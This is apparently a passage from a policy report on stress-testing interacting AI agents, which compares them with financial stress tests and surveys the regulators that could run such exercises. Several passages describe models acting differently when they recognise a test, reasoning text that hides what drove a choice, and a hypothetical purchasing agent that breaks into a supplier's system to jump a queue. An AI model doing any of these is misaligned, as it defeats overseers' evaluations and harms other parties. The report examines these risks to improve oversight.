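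*Magentic Marketplace* (Microsoft Research, 2025) did let agents deal with each other, in a simulated market where assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for competing businesses. The initial experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search function worked ideally, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but results got much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

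This bias could matter a great deal in a shortage. If the three hospital groups' agents all accepted the first offer, they would all turn to whichever fallback supplier replied fastest, even if another had more gloves. A test of one purchasing agent might reveal the bias but not the queue at that supplier. In Microsoft's experiment, one research team again set up the agents on both sides. The experiment studied an ordinary market, so it doesn't show what happens when a main supplier fails.

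The effect of an operator's instructions is clearer in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), which simulates a stock market with language models as traders. The traders differ in strategy, information and starting wealth, and they submit orders to a shared order book, as on a real exchange. Lopez-Lira found that the models consistently followed the strategies he gave them. If that holds outside the simulation, a copy of the underlying model without the operator's instructions could be a poor guide to how the operator's agent trades.

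| Study | What it tests | Do the agents affect one another? | Who sets them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | withdrawals from a fund | yes, through losses to those who stay | one research team |
| Kim and colleagues | errors on set questions and job applications | no | one research team, with many developers' models |
| Microsoft Research | buying and selling services | yes, through offers and payments | one research team |
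| Lopez-Lira | trading shares | yes, through a shared order book | one researcher |

None of the four experiments brings together agents that independent operators have configured for their own purposes. They show that researchers can run interactions between AI agents and measure the results, but they do not test whether operators would hand over working copies of their agents with their real instructions.

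### What a run leaves uncertain

Small changes in set-up can alter an agent's behaviour. In the fund experiment, replacing exact information with private signals was enough to bring the language models into line. A pension fund's agent might sell gilts early under the instruction "always keep enough cash for margin calls" and keep them under "avoid selling at a loss". Its tools matter too, because if the simulated repo desk always answers at once, the agent never has to decide what to do while it waits.

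A result therefore applies only to the versions of the agents that were tested. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight, and a developer can replace the underlying model. Banks also change their plans, but a pension scheme's arrangement with its LDI manager usually changes less often than an agent's prompt. The natural response is to repeat the exercise, which is easier with agents than with banks, provided operators keep supplying current versions.

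Results also differ by chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in two identical runs. More runs give a better picture of the spread of outcomes, but an authority can't use them to predict which outcome the next real crisis will bring. When the investment in the fund game was of middling quality, for instance, the right result to report might be a wide range of withdrawals rather than a single figure.

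Repetition does not help if the agents recognize the test. In the speech *Agents of change* on 30 June, Breeden (2026) referred to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real-life situations. A model may respond to signs that a situation is artificial, such as invented company names or implausibly neat figures. In the French scenario, every market move reaches exactly 125 per cent of its final size on the third day, which might be such a sign.

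Even a modest change in behaviour during a test could seriously mislead an authority. Suppose that AI agents manage the ten leveraged funds whose feedback gain was 0.8. In half of their decisions, they recognize the test and sell only half as much as they would outside it. On average, they sell three-quarters of the true amount, so the measured gain is 0.6. For an initial fall of 2 per cent, the linear formula then gives a total fall of 5 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Repeating the test many times would make the authority more confident in the result without correcting the error.

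An operator can look for this problem by replaying an ordinary past day in the test environment and comparing the agent's actions with those recorded that day. A close match would be reassuring about ordinary days, but it couldn't establish how the agent would behave in a crisis, because the records may not include a real one.

Researchers can also read what a language model writes before it acts. Anand and colleagues used this text to extract the models' predictions about other investors, because they thought asking directly might produce explanations invented afterwards. The method could help find agents that mention being in a test. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its choice, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that an agent did not suspect a test.

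Testing only the agents would also leave out the people who control them. In a crisis, an operator's staff may switch an agent off, raise its limits or overrule its trades. If several operators switched off their buying agents on the same morning, that correlated reaction could be worse than anything the agents did. Running the software cannot show what staff would do, so the authority would have to ask the operators, as the Bank of England asked banks. A realistic exercise would probably combine the agents' observed behaviour with operators' reports of how their staff would act.

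### The Bank of England's plans for AI agents

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for AI-driven market shocks. It also criticized the Bank for waiting to see how the technology developed.

On 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected that criticism and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI. She described scenario analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, which will feed into the Bank's existing tests, including system-wide exercises. The Bank is also adding AI scenarios to tests of how financial firms cope with cyber-attacks and other disruptions. Breeden did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress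 test with firms as participants.

Much of this work doesn't require AI agents. The Bank is concerned, for example, that AI-related share prices could fall sharply after companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. Banks and funds can work through that scenario in the usual way. The simulations of herding by AI trading agents, which Breeden described in the same letter, are much closer to a test of interacting agents. The simulations might also be used to explore whether the goals that operators give their agents could account for the public interest.

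More details followed on 4 June, when the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated financial market. BIS plans to look for the causes of correlated behaviour, examine amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour. It will also compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules. That comparison could help show how much a top-down model misses when it reduces AI agents to such rules.

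In her June speech, Breeden connected these simulations to the Bank's experience with the SWES. She argued that AI makes multi-round exercises more important and should transform how central banks run them. She suggested that the work could help determine whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She also raised the possibility of a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the financial system in which authorities could study how participants interact.

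This work has been announced, but neither Breeden's letter nor her speech contains findings on how AI trading agents behave under stress. BIS still listed the project as ongoing at the end of August. Its planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report.

There may also be few real trading agents to test yet. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly. Researchers who want to study AI portfolio managers therefore largely have to build their own. The BIS lists two central banks and no trading firms as partners in Project Logos, so any herding the project finds may not occur among the agents firms eventually use.

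## How stress tests can mislead

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, US supervisors tried once to set capital requirements with a stress test. It covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies that buy or guarantee home mortgages. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, the last of which ended in June 2008. That September the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt part of the test to find out why it had given no warning.

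### An old model and a mild scenario

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, used a statistical model to forecast how many mortgages would default over ten years of stress. The two companies needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus 30 per cent of that amount for other risks. OFHEO had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it after the test began in 2002.

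Meanwhile, borrowers' behaviour changed. A mortgage for more than 90 per cent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60 per cent in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the old model the true path of house prices and interest rates, it estimated a two-year default rate of about 0.5 per cent at the end of 2007, when the actual rate was about 2 per cent.

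The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall 11 per cent from their peak, but they actually fell almost 18 per cent. It had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, although mortgages are most likely to default when they are only a few years old.

The law set minimum capital for guaranteed mortgages at 0.45 per cent of their value. The table shows when expected losses under stress would first have exceeded that minimum in different versions of the test.

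| Default model | House prices in the scenario | Losses exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's path | third quarter of 2008 |
| OFHEO's original | actual path after 2006 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | OFHEO's path | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | actual path after 2006 | by the third quarter of 2006 |

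Updating the model or using the true house prices would each have given about nine months' more warning. A better model combined with the true prices would have given two years.

These calculations cover only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, and they benefit from hindsight. In 2006 an official would have had to choose a fall in house prices with no national precedent in the available data. Frame and colleagues don't consider the mild scenario a flaw in itself, because a test harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the assumption that prices would rise at first.

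Even the improved test counted only the mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Taken literally, the results implied that the companies could have survived the same housing bust two years earlier with no capital.

European stress tests also passed banks that soon ran into serious trouble. The 2010 test assumed that no EU government would default, and it applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, not to the larger amounts they meant to keep. The two biggest Irish banks passed in July, and by the end of November Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The 2011 test measured capital but did not examine whether a bank could keep borrowing. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia finished the severe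 scenario with a core capital ratio of 10.4 per cent, more than double the pass mark, but governments had to rescue it in October, when it could no longer renew its short-term borrowing.

A harsher scenario doesn't always expose a bank's weaknesses. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had bought large amounts of long-dated bonds, and these lost value when US interest rates rose by more than four percentage points in a year. The bank was not due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024, but even if it had been tested earlier, the severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a recession with low or falling interest rates, which would have supported the value of its bonds. A deeper recession with even lower rates might have made the bank look safer.

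The usual remedy is to use several different kinds of scenario. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, argues that a single scenario cannot cover the relevant risks, and that banks and supervisors should each build their own models. In the main US test, however, banks have faced only one severe scenario a year since 2020, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on Risk.net. A rule that the Federal Reserve adopted in September 2026 adds a little variety. The Federal Reserve will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss, as TNOnline reported in *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*.

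A test of AI agents could go wrong in the same ways. Suppose an organizer tests hospital groups' purchasing agents by taking their main supplier offline for a day, then for a week. The agents cope both times because they notice that the supplier has stopped responding and look for another. In a real failure, the supplier's agent might keep accepting orders for gloves it doesn't have, and testing a longer outage would not show how the buyers respond to that. An organizer that simulates the supplier with last year's records would repeat OFHEO's mistake with the model. The results would also leave out any agents that operators deploy after the test, as OFHEO's results left out the mortgages of 2006 and 2007.

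### Preparing for a known test

OFHEO left its model alone partly because the law required a test that anyone with the right data could reproduce. The agency therefore published every equation and parameter, and had to consult the public before making any change. Frame and colleagues believe this turned the test into "a compliance exercise". It gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac less reason to invest in their own risk management, and would have allowed them to take risks that the model captured poorly. Politics probably mattered as well, since both companies lobbied heavily and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget.

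Banks can exploit a published model without breaking any rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the supervisor's model predicts a 4 per cent loss in a crisis on each of two kinds of loan. The prediction is right for the safer kind, but the riskier kind would lose 8 per cent and pays more interest. A bank that knows the model can earn more by moving £50 billion from the safer loans to the riskier ones, which would add £2 billion to its losses in a crisis without changing the losses the model predicts.

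For years, the Federal Reserve kept many details of its models secret, partly to prevent this. Banks complained that the results were subjective and hard to predict, and in 2024 the industry sued. The Federal Reserve then proposed to publish its models and invite comments on them. Its Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Board will now ask for public comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.

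Two governors had set out the opposing arguments in October 2025, each in a *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* of the tests. Waller (2025) argued that disclosure would make the Board more accountable, increase confidence that the process was fair, and bring in comments that could improve the models. He also thought banks were entitled to know how supervisors calculate a requirement that affects them so much. Barr (2025) replied that disclosure would make the test less credible, and that an "ossified exercise" would give false comfort about the banks. In an earlier statement, which the Federal Reserve (2025) published in April, he had described a one-way ratchet, in which banks have an incentive to object to the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that underestimate their losses.

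Keeping the test model secret can also cause problems. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies a regulator that must choose how much of its model to reveal. If banks don't know the model, they may avoid useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can correct this by making the test easier, but revealing part of the model may still be better, for example if capital shortfalls would do little harm.

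The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr's worry about slow updating more than his worry about gaming. Frame and colleagues measured the effect of the outdated model, but not how far the companies changed their business to suit it. The new US rules are more flexible than OFHEO's because they provide for changes to the models every year. But some of the predictability Barr fears may already exist. Feldberg (2024), who studies financial crises at Yale, told a congressional committee that earlier disclosures had left the tests at risk of being too predictable.

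AI operators could prepare for a known scenario much faster than banks, because a bank needs months to rebuild its loan book, while an operator can add a line to an agent's instructions in a minute. If the published scenario involves a glove shortage, an operator might add "never order more than your usual amount from a fallback supplier", and the agent would then behave well in the test. The rule might also help in a real glove shortage, but it wouldn't help with a shortage of syringes that the agent orders through a different kind of supplier.

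An AI agent could be prepared for a stress test without its operator intending it. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which could include the test scenario and commentary on how participants should have responded. This would add to the problem of models that behave differently when they recognize a test. An organizer could publish the method and the kinds of shock it might use, but keep the details of each scenario secret until the run. Operators could then check that the test was fair without knowing the answers.

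### Convergence on the regulator's model

Publishing the results also changes how banks behave, even if the model stays secret. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) argues that published results can help investors discipline weak banks, but can also encourage banks to make worse decisions to improve their test results.

Stress tests can lead banks to copy one another. *Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the regulator has imperfect information and so labels some healthy banks as risky. Suppose two portfolios are equally sound, but the regulator understands only one of them well. A bank with the other portfolio is more likely to be wrongly labelled risky, so it has a reason to switch. If most banks do the same, the financial system becomes less diverse, and a shock to the favoured portfolio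 hits them all.

An earlier version of Dogra and Rhee's paper, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (2017), found that once banks have chosen their portfolios, it is always best to publish the stress test results, because this restores confidence. But banks that expect publication choose more similar portfolios. A regulator would therefore do better to commit in advance to a different policy, but would be tempted to break that commitment in a crisis.

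Some evidence suggests that stress-tested banks converge. In *United They Fall*, Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021) found that tested US banks became more alike in their exposure to risk after annual stress tests became law, while banks outside the tests did not. In a 2022 draft, they reported that the correlation between pairs of banks' share returns had tripled. They also found that a bank's portfolio became more like those of other banks after it failed a test.

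The comparison with untested banks makes it less likely that a general change in the economy explains the result. But the law applied the tests to the largest banks, which also faced other new rules after the crisis, so the tests may not explain the whole result.

The correlation formula given earlier shows how much such a change could matter. Suppose 32 banks have equally variable returns, and the correlation between any two of them rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The typical swing in their average return grows by about 65 per cent, even though no single bank has become riskier.

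A public test of AI agents could also make the agents more alike if it produced a pass mark or a ranking. Operators might choose whichever developer's model had done best and copy the instructions of agents that had passed. Each operator would have a sensible reason for its choice, but the agents would become more likely to make the same mistake on the same day. An exercise without grades, such as the SWES, gives participants less reason to converge, but general advice based on its findings could still lead many of them to make the same change.

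### Results that go out of date

The SWES started from balance sheets dated 31 October 2023, when hedge funds lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. Because tighter repo terms can force such borrowers to sell gilts, the change could have added up to £5 billion of gilt sales in the same scenario.

That is more than the £4.7 billion of gilts that non-banks sold in the whole exercise. It is also ten times the £0.5 billion of extra long-dated sales that would have used up what market makers were still willing to buy. Not all the additional sales would have been of long-dated gilts, and other buyers might have come forward. Still, by the time the Bank published its finding that the gilt market would hold, one sector had built up new positions that could have been enough to reverse that finding.

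The Bank of England warned in its report that different starting positions would have led to different outcomes. It plans to update the findings periodically, using its own models and continued contact with firms. Some findings stay valid longer than others. Banks' reluctance to lend more through repo in a crisis, for example, doesn't depend on how much hedge funds owed in October 2023, and it matters more now that the funds have borrowed more.

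US supervisors have deliberately accepted some delay in updating banks' capital requirements. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* from February's freeze on banks' capital buffers, saying it left them at "outdated levels". From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average the results of a bank's last two tests. If a bank's capital falls by 2 percentage points in one test and by 4 in the next, the average is 3, so the requirement at first reflects only half the deterioration. In return, the Board expects the changes to roughly halve year-to-year swings in requirements, which makes it easier for banks to plan.

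The SWES took 17 months from launch to final report, and AI agents change much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that a new model took the lead after a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about ten times during an exercise as long as the SWES.

This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because operators don't replace their agents' models every time another developer takes the lead. Many keep one version for months so that their systems stay predictable. But when an operator does switch, its agent may react differently to a refusal, a delay or a low price. In finance, positions shift quickly and habits tend to last, so the SWES's findings about behaviour are likely to stay useful for longer than its totals. With AI agents, findings about how a particular version behaves could well go out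 of date before the operators' contracts, spending limits and shared suppliers change.

### What firms report and what they do

An exploratory exercise also depends on the quality of participants' answers. Banque de France and the Bank of England concede that its non-binding nature can "weaken execution discipline". For example, a treasurer who writes "we would borrow against our bonds" may not have asked the back office whether the bonds are in the right account, or how long it would take to move them.

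Some of the borrowing that Silicon Valley Bank planned to rely on in a crisis was not available in practice. The Federal Reserve reviewed the bank's collapse in April 2023 and found that it had failed its internal liquidity tests, had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis, and had changed some of its assumptions in ways that made its risks look smaller. The bank had not taken a test loan from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility in 2022, and when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, it could not move enough collateral there in time. Better preparation might not have saved the bank from such a large run.

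Emergency planners in other fields have had similar experiences. In *Stress Testing Governance*, Van Loo (2022) describes how US agencies rehearsed for a pandemic spreading from China the year before Covid-19, and for a hurricane hitting New Orleans before Katrina in 2005. He concludes that such exercises have too often failed to improve readiness much. Both scenarios were close to what happened, so more accurate ones would have done little good unless officials had also acted on what they learned.

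Authorities can reduce the damage from careless answers by treating them as leads instead of facts. Banque de France and the Bank of England say that supervisors should carefully check any worrying signal against verified data and investigate further before acting on it. But this catches only the answers that look worrying. If a firm wrongly reports that it has a reliable source of cash, supervisors have less reason to check its answer.

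With AI agents, an authority could check some of these reassuring answers directly. Suppose an operator reports that its purchasing agent can't spend more than £1 million a day. The authority can simulate a large shortage for a copy of the agent and see whether it stops at £1 million. It might find that the limit applies to each order and that the agent can place fifty orders a day. The person who wrote the answer may have honestly relied on the policy without checking the software. The authority would instead need a rehearsal to check a promise that a manager would switch the agent off within ten minutes.

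### Evidence that stress tests help

Stress tests that missed a weak bank are easy to find because a bank that collapses after passing makes news. Banks that would have collapsed without the test are much harder to identify.

The best evidence that stress tests help comes from the 2009 US test, the SCAP. According to Frame and colleagues, it was widely seen as credible and reduced uncertainty about the banks' financial strength. The Systemic Risk Centre credits stress testing with helping to end the financial crisis. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a series Microsoft commissioned, Judge ranks bank stress tests among the most important regulatory innovations to come out of the crisis.

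The Treasury's offer of capital contributed to this success along with the published figures, and Frame and colleagues consider the offer critical. Investors who read about a shortfall also knew that the Treasury would fill it. The European tests of 2010 and 2011 had no comparable common fund behind them, and supervisors had more reason to fear the consequences of a harsh result. It is hard to separate the effect of the SCAP's published figures from the effect of the Treasury's capital.

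Kupiec (2018), in *Inside the black box*, points out that little is known about the accuracy of the stress test models that supervisors use to set capital requirements. One reason is that a stress test predicts what would happen in a particular scenario, and that scenario almost never occurs. Frame and colleagues could check OFHEO's model because house prices did collapse and they had data on the individual mortgages. A capital requirement can still be useful even if the forecast behind it is wrong, because extra capital also absorbs losses from causes outside the scenario.

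A system-wide exercise doesn't automatically lead firms to hold more capital or cash, so its value depends more on what people learn from it. Firms in the SWES told officials they had improved their own stress tests, for instance by estimating their cash and collateral needs together, and had brought together departments that would have to cooperate in a crisis. These are the firms' own reports, and no crisis has yet tested the improvements.

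The Bank of England describes the scenario and its outcomes as hypothetical and "not a forecast". Findings about how participants depend on one another can still be useful. A fund that expects a loan its bank would refuse has a problem worth fixing, whether or not gilt yields ever rise by 115 basis points in ten days. But calling the scenario hypothetical is a weaker defence of broader conclusions. The Bank also said that the exercise illustrated how the gilt market had become more resilient since 2022. That is a claim about the real market, and the later change in hedge fund borrowing puts it in doubt.

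An exercise with AI agents would need the same distinction. If it revealed that three hospital groups' agents all rely on one fallback supplier with too little stock, the hospitals could act on that without knowing whether or when the main supplier will fail. If the agents got through the scenario without a shortage, the organizer could report that result only for those versions of the agents and that shock. To call the ecosystem safe, the organizer would need evidence that its simulations match real disruptions, and financial supervisors have little such evidence even for banks.

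## Who could run an exercise across AI operators, and with what powers

For the SWES, about 50 competing firms told the Bank of England how they would act in a crisis, including which clients they would turn away. They would have been unlikely to share this with one another. The Bank could ask because regulators have legal power over many of these firms and because it promised to limit what it did with the answers. No public body has the same combination of powers and trust across AI operators, though several have parts of it.

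### How a financial authority convenes rivals

Banks and insurers need permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to do business, and they answer its questions throughout the year. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises asset managers, and The Pensions Regulator oversees pension schemes. A bank can decline to join an exploratory exercise, but it will still have to deal with its supervisor afterwards.

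The Bank of England cannot compel private equity firms to take part, so it relied on their consent for its second exercise, on private markets. In January 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government keep the Bank's powers under review, depending on how the exercise turned out. The Bank's governor replied by emphasising collaboration and keeping costs down for the firms, many of which have their headquarters abroad (Bailey, 2026). He also mentioned the government's target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25 per cent, which would make a compulsory exercise harder to justify.

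Firms also benefit from taking part. Banque de France and the Bank of England report that participants in the French and British exercises said they had learned how their plans compared with those of their peers. Firms can also influence the exercise. In the first SWES they commented on the reporting forms before the Bank finalised them, and in the second they can comment on draft conclusions. These comments help to catch mistakes, but they also let firms argue for gentler wording.

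No single authority holds all the data, so authorities sign memoranda of understanding that set out how they will share firms' information and keep it secure. An exercise with AI agents might need similar agreements between financial, competition and data protection authorities, and probably between countries.

Finally, the authority publishes only combined results. The Bank of England has promised that its reports on private markets will not include commercially sensitive information or any information about individual firms. Totals conceal a firm's figures only if enough other firms contribute to them. If an authority published the combined lending plans of two banks, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. This could be a serious problem for AI, where a handful of developers supply many of the models.

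### Candour and accountability

Firms are more likely to answer candidly if the authorities promise, as the French authorities did, not to use the answers in supervising individual firms. Without that promise, a bank has little reason to admit that it would abandon a client or that its plan for raising cash is weak.

But the promise makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Parliament and the public can learn that most banks would refuse to lend more through repo, but not which ones. If a firm with a poor plan failed a year later, the authority would have to explain what it had known and why it had not acted.

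The promise also doesn't give firms immunity, since Banque de France and the Bank of England let supervisors intervene once they have verified a worrying answer. Supervisors can't penalize a firm for the answer itself, but they can use it to decide where to look. A cautious firm will notice this and may leave out its most embarrassing weaknesses.

The conflict would be sharper with AI agents because an organizer would have records of what the agents did as well as their operators' predictions. Suppose a purchasing agent in a simulated shortage breaks into the supplier's system and moves its order to the front of the queue. The operator may not have known it could do this. If the authority can punish the operator, others will keep their agents out of the next exercise, but if it has promised not to act, it may have to leave a dangerous agent in use.

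US aviation partly addresses this by letting pilots report their own safety mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. An AI exercise could similarly have one body run the tests and another enforce the law. Operators would have a fixed period to correct the problems the tests revealed, and the organizer would tell them in advance which findings it would have to pass on, such as evidence that an agent was already harming real customers.

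### From results to remedies

The Bank of England considered minimum haircuts and greater use of central clearing in its 2025 discussion paper on gilt repo, which drew on the first SWES.

Central clearing could help banks lend more in a crisis. Suppose a bank borrows £100 million from one fund through repo and lends £100 million to another. Both deals add to its balance sheet, which capital rules limit. If they go through the same central counterparty and end on the same day, the bank can generally offset them and has room to lend more. But funds then have to post margin to the central counterparty, and far more of the market depends on that one institution.

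The Bank has also created an emergency repo facility for non-banks, which opened for applications in January 2025. Pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds with large enough gilt holdings can sign up in advance. If the gilt market is severely disrupted, the Bank can activate the facility and lend them cash against their gilts so that they don't have to sell. The Bank had been planning the facility since the gilt crisis, so the SWES did not prompt it, but the exercise strengthened the argument for it by showing how few banks would lend more. One drawback is that firms that count on the facility may keep less cash of their own.

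No one can create surgical gloves in a crisis the way a central bank can create money, so for the three hospital groups the closest equivalent of an emergency loan would be a stockpile that a health authority released when the main supplier failed. The equivalent of central clearing would be a shared ordering desk that received all three agents' requests before the supplier committed any stock. The desk would have orders for 240 pallets against a stock of 150 and could divide the stock by need. Like a central counterparty, it would also become something that everyone depended on.

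If an exercise showed that many agents would stop working when one model or online service failed, the remedy might be a backup. In a July letter on AI and cybersecurity, Bailey (2026) wrote that the Bank was considering a "stand-in facility" to maintain a minimum level of important financial services after a cyber-attack. For agents, the stand-in could be a simpler model or a manual procedure. It would need enough capacity for all the operators that might switch to it on the same day.

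Some remedies need only a limit on agents' behaviour. In the earlier example of 200 agents resending requests to a slow service, the feedback gain was 0.8 and a delay of two seconds grew to ten. Halving the number of requests each agent resends would reduce the gain to 0.4, and the delay would grow to only 3.3 seconds. The service's owner could impose this limit without any new law by rejecting repeated requests. A limit on how fast agents can sell bonds, by contrast, would need the agreement of trading venues or their regulators. An organizer therefore has to know who could act on each kind of finding, or the exercise may correctly identify a problem that nobody involved can fix.

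### Drills in which staff respond together

Financial firms have rehearsed cyber-attacks together for more than a decade. In Waking Shark II, in November 2013, staff from investment banks, market infrastructure companies, financial authorities and government agencies worked through a sustained attack on wholesale markets. Finextra's *Bank of England publishes report into cyber-resilience exercise* describes the exercise's purpose as testing how firms communicated with one another and with the authorities. An industry body, the Securities Industry Business Continuity Management Group, organised it, and the Bank of England published the findings.

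Since then, the Bank has held sector-wide drills called SIMEX about every two years. Staff in a drill can react to one another within minutes, whereas firms in the SWES wrote their answers separately over several weeks. If one bank stops sending payments because it fears a malware infection, the others must decide whether to hold back theirs and whom to call first.

This makes drills a useful precedent for testing human decisions in an AI exercise, such as when an operator's staff would switch off an agent or warn other operators. A drill's main weakness is that people know nothing real is at stake. Drills also last hours rather than weeks and are expensive to repeat, so they are better at showing where responsibilities are confused than how large a loss is likely to be.

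In the July letter, Bailey said the Bank's system-wide cyber tests would probably need to put more weight on disruption at many firms at once, and on failures that spread through technology suppliers. He explained that AI can find software weaknesses so quickly that firms may have to install many more fixes in much less time. Each fix makes a firm safer, but hurried changes can also cause outages, which can spread through connected systems.

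### Powers over AI developers

Of the public bodies considered here, the European Commission's AI Office has the broadest legal powers over AI developers. It oversees general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

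But the power to evaluate applies to a particular model, either to check that its developer complies with the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Act contains no power to order several companies into one exercise. The AI Office might obtain access to several models separately and then test them together, which the Act doesn't clearly rule out. That would still test the models without the instructions, tools and limits of the operators that use them. Most of those operators answer to national authorities rather than the AI Office.

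The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the technical skill to run a joint exercise but no statutory power to require one. Developers give it access voluntarily. Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England was working with the Institute on the risks that AI agents might pose to financial stability. The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements with developers. Either body could invite several companies to a joint test, but any company could decline.

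Other arrangements also apply to each company separately. Illinois has passed a law under which auditors examine one AI developer's safety practices at a time. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

In the same month, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn far more about a developer's agents than a visiting auditor could. But they couldn't see how a rival's agents would respond unless the same evaluators worked at both companies and both let them combine what they knew. Even then, they couldn't observe the banks, hospitals and suppliers that deploy the agents.

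### The UK regime for critical third parties

UK financial regulation comes closest to providing a power to require a joint exercise. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. In *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the Bank of England, PRA and FCA explain that the Treasury usually designates suppliers on their recommendation. The regulators look first at how many financial firms use a supplier and how important those firms are, and then at how losing the supplier would affect essential financial services.

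In July 2026 the UK government announced the first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, but Breeden has confirmed that an AI supplier could qualify if its failure would endanger financial stability.

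Each designated company must write a plan for handling a serious failure of its service and keeping its customers informed. A binding rule in the FCA's *Assurance, scenario testing and incident management playbook exercise* (2025) requires the company to rehearse that plan with a representative sample of its financial customers. It must do so within 12 months of designation and at least every two years after that. The first deadline for the four cloud companies is therefore July 2027.

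The regulators can order a rehearsal sooner or more often, for example to check that a company has learned from a real failure, and can ask it to test particular scenarios. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *SS6/24* (2024), which sets out what they expect of these companies, recommends repeating a scenario with added complications, such as a longer outage or false rumours in the media. After each rehearsal, the company has to report to the regulators and share the results with the financial firms that use its service.

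If the Treasury designated a developer whose model runs agents at 30 banks, regulators could use these rules to require the developer to rehearse a sudden loss of the model with a sample of those banks. Several banks might then discover that they all planned to switch to the same second developer, which couldn't serve them all. The SWES found the same kind of mismatched expectations in repo.

However, the power has several gaps. It binds only the supplier. The regulators think attending is in customers' own interest, and acknowledge that a rehearsal needs a critical mass of them to work, but their rules don't require customers to attend. A rehearsal also centres on one supplier, so it wouldn't bring together agents built on several developers' models unless the other developers chose to join. Finally, the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating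 a company's cloud business doesn't automatically bring every AI model it sells under their supervision.

The regime also deals with services that fail or suffer disruption, but a model that leads agents at 30 banks to sell the same bond on the same morning may be working as its developer intended. The regulators already expect companies to test for a disruption during a major update, and they could perhaps get closer to this problem by adapting that scenario. In an AI version, the developer would release a faulty update that made agents sell more readily than usual, and the banks would have to notice and respond. It is uncertain whether the regulators could require the banks' agents themselves to take part.

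| Convener | Whom it can reach | What it can require | Can it require a joint exercise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | developers of general-purpose models | documents, access to a model, changes | no |
| UK AI Security Institute | developers that agree | nothing | no |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | developers that agree | nothing | no |
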